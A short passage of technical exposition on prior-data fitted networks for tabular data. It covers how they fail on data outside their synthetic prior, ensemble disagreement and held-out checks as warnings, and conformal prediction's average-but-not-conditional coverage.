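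Exact Bayesian inference shares this weakness, but a PFN has another. On a real dataset unlike anything its synthetic prior can generate, no training example constrains the output, and Hülskamp and colleagues note that there is no exact posterior prediction to compare it with. They expect separately trained PFNs to disagree more in such cases, which gives users a partial warning. Users can also check a PFN on held-out rows from the real source, without relying on the synthetic prior. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies conformal prediction for PFNs. If the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction restores average coverage even when the prior is wrong, but not coverage for each row.
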